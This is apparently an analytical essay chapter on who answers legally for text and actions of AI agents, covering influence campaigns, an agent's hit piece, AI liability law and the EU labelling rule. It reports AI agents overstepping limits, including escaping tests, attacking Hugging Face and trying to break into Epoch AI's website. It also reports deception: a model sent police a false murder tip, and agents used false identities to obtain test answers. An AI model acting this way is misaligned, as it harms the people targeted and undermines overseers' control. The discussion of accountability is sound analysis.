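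Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates such campaigns from one to six, and gave the Iranian campaign a four and the Russian one a five. The ratings describe how far the material spread, for instance into the press or politicians' remarks, and don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operators also asked ChatGPT to find events they had no part in but could take credit for, so their own reports of success are poor evidence. But OpenAI found that false stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Editors who published the articles gave them a credibility that their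 authors could not have created alone.

### Where the editors failed

One of the invented writers was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelancer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that his columns appeared in several publications, including Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. A campaign article also reached the Port St. Joe Star, a small Florida newspaper, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with material for years. The newspaper's publisher told The Washington Post that he had not checked the writer's identity because he trusted PeaceVoice.

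The newspaper relied on PeaceVoice, which had evidently not found out that the writer was invented. Another editor wouldn't have helped if that editor had also assumed that somebody else knew the writer. Something similar may have happened at Ars Technica, where a draft from a colleague looked already checked.

| | OpenAI's manuscripts | The Iranian articles |
|---|---|---|
| Did readers know that a model was involved? | Yes | No |
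| Who could answer for the text? | OpenAI | Nobody whom a reader could identify |
| Who had checked it? | A computer, for about 42% of the main results | The operators, and editors who may have looked only at the text |
| When did the first withdrawal come? | After one day | Some outlets removed articles after OpenAI's report, up to 15 months after publication |

The manuscripts had some advantages besides their label. Their release attracted mathematicians all over the world, and a proof is either valid or invalid, whereas an opinion column can mislead people without containing a false sentence. But mathematicians could see from the label which results still needed checking, and they knew where to send an objection. A reader who doubted Hoskins could only have written to him or to an editor who had never met him.

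PeaceVoice has since tightened its AI policy, and Middle East Monitor has taken the articles down and is reviewing how it handles submissions. A stricter AI policy on its own would probably do little, because an invented writer can deny using ChatGPT, but it would catch an honest writer who admits to using it to improve her English. The editors would have gained more by finding out who had sent the article.

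A ten-minute video call with each new contributor would have taken the editors only 14 hours in total over 15 months, even if all seven invented writers had approached 12 outlets each. The operators could have hired an actor for the calls, but that would have cost more than asking ChatGPT for another email. An editor might not even have needed to call Hoskins. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran.

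## Who answers for what an agent or its intermediary publishes

Readers of the Hoskins columns couldn't hold their author responsible because he didn't exist. An agent's message usually has a real person or company behind it, but a reader harmed by it may not be able to find them. If they are found, they may say that they never saw the message, or that they saw it but had no way to check it.

| Arrangement | Whom an outsider can identify | Who knew what the message said | Who could have prevented the harm |
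|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | The account, and the operator only if the operator gives a name | Possibly nobody | The operator, through permissions, and the model's maker, through training |
| A person approves | Usually the organisation, seldom the approver | The approver, if they read it | The approver, and whoever decided how much time they had |
| A person relays | The person who sent it | That person, if they read it | That person |

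### An account with nobody behind it

When the AI agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post, Shambaugh could see which account had done it but not whose account it was. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported soon afterwards that the agent was still active on GitHub and that nobody had claimed responsibility for it. Shambaugh therefore had no one to ask for a retraction. He could publish a reply or ask the websites to remove the post, but American law generally doesn't make a website liable for what its users write.

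He could also have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to order GitHub to disclose the account's details. That takes months and costs money, and the details might have been false. Even if he had learned the defendant's real name, he might have lost, since American courts often treat an accusation of prejudice as an opinion, which the law protects.

According to The Decoder, Shambaugh worries more broadly that hiring, journalism and the legal system all assume that actions trace back to real people. The operator eventually wrote to him with an explanation, but anonymously, so he still had nobody to hold accountable. Websites could reduce this problem by requiring a verified owner before an agent's account can post, and they wouldn't need to make the owner's name public. An operator could still lie and register the agent as a human, but the requirement would burden honest operators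 very little.

### A false report that no person knowingly made

The Philadelphia police learned who was responsible because Anthropic told them. Even so, the criminal law is hard to apply to the false tip. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to give the police information about an offence when the person giving it "knows he has no information", and The Indian Express points out that the law specifies "a person".

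The tip seems to fit the offence, since it claimed a memory of seeing someone and there was no such memory. But a language model isn't a person in law. Anthropic is one, because Pennsylvania counts companies as persons, but it didn't know about the tip when the model sent it. The employees who designed the test knew that a model would try out tasks on random pages, which is much less than knowing that it would lie to detectives. FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* reports that the police were working with the city's law department on the matter.

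An offence that depends on knowledge is easier to prove against a human intermediary who reads what she approves than against one who doesn't. If an employee had read the tip and approved it, she would have known that nobody had seen anything, and the offence would fit her quite well. If she had approved it without reading it, she could truthfully say that she didn't know what it claimed.

### Demands for prompt disclosure

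The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable and said that Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards so that its tests don't affect city systems "without the city's knowledge", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The Federal Trade Commission's spokesman, Joe Gabriel Simonson, said that after disclosing an incident a company must also take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm".

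Immediate disclosure would have helped less than these statements suggest. If Anthropic had told the police on the day it discovered the tip, they would have heard only nine days sooner. The rest of the delay happened because nobody had read the transcripts.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can reward a company for not looking for incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", so the deadline never starts for a developer that never reviews its transcripts. The law's definition of such an incident concerns catastrophic risks and loss of control that injures or kills someone, so a false tip in a spam folder would almost certainly fall outside it.

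Companies have often been slow to disclose incidents even without such a loophole. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would lean toward disclosing an incident even when unsure whether it mattered. This is a sensible default, although the company still decides what counts as an incident.

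### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The case is about agents breaking into computer systems, but California's argument could also apply to an agent that writes to strangers. The state argues that a company must answer for what its agents do if it should have seen the harm coming. The claims below are allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on them.

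The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. California alleges that during training and experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards that its public models have. In the weeks before the attack, the state says, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

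The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. When the attorney general issued subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

California's argument from foreseeability avoids the difficulty in Pennsylvania. California claims that OpenAI chose the models, the test environment and the amount of supervision, and that a reasonable company would have expected trouble from that combination. It doesn't claim that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack or knew about it as it happened.

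OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. If every laboratory has seen its agents misbehave, it is harder for any of them to call the next incident a surprise, though it may well be unfair to sue only one company.

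California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Public nuisance fits unwanted messages fairly well, because a person who loses two minutes to an agent's email is unlikely to sue, but a state could act for thousands of such people.

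The complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That amount would be trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count many more violations, for example one for each customer who relied on a misleading statement. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company tests models. Either would probably cost OpenAI much more.

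A nonprofit law group had already sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI told ABC News that the nonprofit's suit was "completely without merit".

### The lawyer who didn't read his brief

Courts have found it much easier to assign responsibility when a lawyer files invented citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, for example, which a California appeals court decided in September 2025, a lawyer had drafted his brief himself, asked ChatGPT to improve the writing, run the result through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed it without reading it. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

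The lawyer said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent quotations. The judges rejected this excuse and held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a document he files, whether it came from an AI program or anywhere else. They fined him $10,000, told him to give his client a copy of the decision, and had another sent to the State Bar, which disciplines lawyers.

This reasoning has the opposite effect to Pennsylvania's offence. The lawyer's wrong was failing to check the quotations, so the court didn't need to find that he knew they were false. Not reading the brief made his position worse. Using other AI programs didn't help him, because software couldn't take over his duty to check.

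The judges also refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications or reported them to the court. That seems a little hard on them, since they hadn't written the brief, but it gives recipients a reason to check what they receive.

The rule works for lawyers because they can reasonably follow it. A lawyer chooses the tools, can look up a citation in minutes, and can refuse to file a document that isn't ready. In the federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry, and if he hasn't, his firm normally shares responsibility for the violation. An employee who has to approve 200 drafts a week has much less control over the work, so the same rule would be harsher on her.

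### The European labelling rule and its exception

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use AI to generate or alter text to disclose this when they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not address who pays for any harm the text causes. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but not this one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

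The rule covers only published text, so it would not apply to the email to Rob Pike or to a letter about a refund. It also doesn't apply to someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Separately, Article 50(1) requires companies that supply AI systems meant to deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

Publishers don't have to label a text if it has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate exemption covers uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations.

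Suppose a news website's software writes an article about a local election, and an editor looks at it for 20 seconds before publishing it. The website has editorial responsibility, and a human has looked at the text. The Act doesn't define human review or state how thorough it has to be, so the website could argue that the article needs no label.

That argument probably shouldn't succeed. The exception makes sense only if the editor's work gives readers some of the protection the label would have given them, and a 20-second glance gives them almost none. European courts tend to read exceptions narrowly. The word "process" also suggests more than a click, although a publisher could call a very quick routine a process.

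Enforcement is harder, because readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was reviewed. The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, would have had publishers who rely on the exception keep records, including who held editorial responsibility, when the review took place, and what staff and procedures it involved. If a record showed one editor approving 60 articles in an hour, a regulator could reasonably reject the claim of review. But the name and date on the record would be the same whether the editor checked every quotation or only skimmed the article.

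A review done in good faith can satisfy the exception and still miss an error. Ars Technica's article about Shambaugh contained invented quotations, but it would probably have qualified because it had two human authors and a publisher that took responsibility for it. The second condition seems more useful than the first in such a case. It doesn't prevent the mistake, but it gives the person misquoted someone to write to who can correct the article.

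### Whose dog is it?

Bruce Schneier thinks responsibility for an AI agent is as simple as responsibility for a dog. When a dog bites someone, its owner is responsible and can't say that "the dog went rogue", he told the Daily Caller News Foundation for *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. He thinks companies that deploy autonomous agents are using the agents' autonomy to avoid responsibility.

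In 2024, Air Canada tried something close to the rogue-dog defence. After its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, even though no employee had written the false answer, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

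In California, a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner had no reason to expect it. Under a similar rule for agents, a stranger harmed by one wouldn't have to prove what the operator knew or which engineer made the mistake. The rule would also give operators a reason to close channels that their agents don't need.

But an agent may have more than one plausible owner. In October 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task, and often told them to "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". Some agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, and used false identities to ask its staff for test answers. Epoch didn't know about the first experiment beforehand.

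Trajectory Labs looks most like the dog's owner, since it chose the task and the wording and let some of the agents use the internet. Google is closer to the breeder, but its safeguards were switched on and didn't stop the attempt, so it may deserve part of the blame. Epoch shouldn't have to settle how the two share the blame before it can get a remedy. It could claim from Trajectory Labs, which could then try to recover some of the money from Google.

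Schneier's rule also doesn't help victims if they can't find the agent's owner, as Shambaugh couldn't, or if the owner has no money. For cars, some countries address this by requiring registration and insurance. The same requirements would be excessive for an agent that only drafts letters, but they are easier to defend for one that can write to thousands of strangers.

### The person who takes the blame

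Adding a reviewer gives a company someone else to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In her account, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company that built it.

The best-known example is probably the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The car's safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but they also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to prevent the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually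 works.

Uber's safety driver deserved some of the blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. Reviewers who never faced consequences would also have less reason to pay attention. But it is unfair to treat her inattention as the whole explanation, because Uber had assigned one person to a monotonous task that people are known to do badly.

An employee who gets 90 seconds to approve each email can end up in the same position. If she approves an email with the wrong refund date, the software will record her approval but not that she had no time to check the date. The customer can normally claim from the company, because employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes their staff make at work. But the approval record makes it easy for the company to discipline her and leave the workload unchanged.

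Schneier's view and Elish's worry can be reconciled, because the operator can answer to the injured person in every case, whether or not somebody approved the message. The reviewer's responsibility to the operator should depend instead on whether she had the time, information and authority to refuse. The lawyer in *Noland* deserved his fine by that test. The employee with 90 seconds would deserve blame for approving an obviously insulting email, but not for missing a refund policy that she had no time to find.

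European law contains part of this test elsewhere. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants, will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For recruitment software, that duty starts in December 2027. The exception in Article 50(4) has no such requirement, so a publisher could assign the review to a junior employee with no authority to reject anything.
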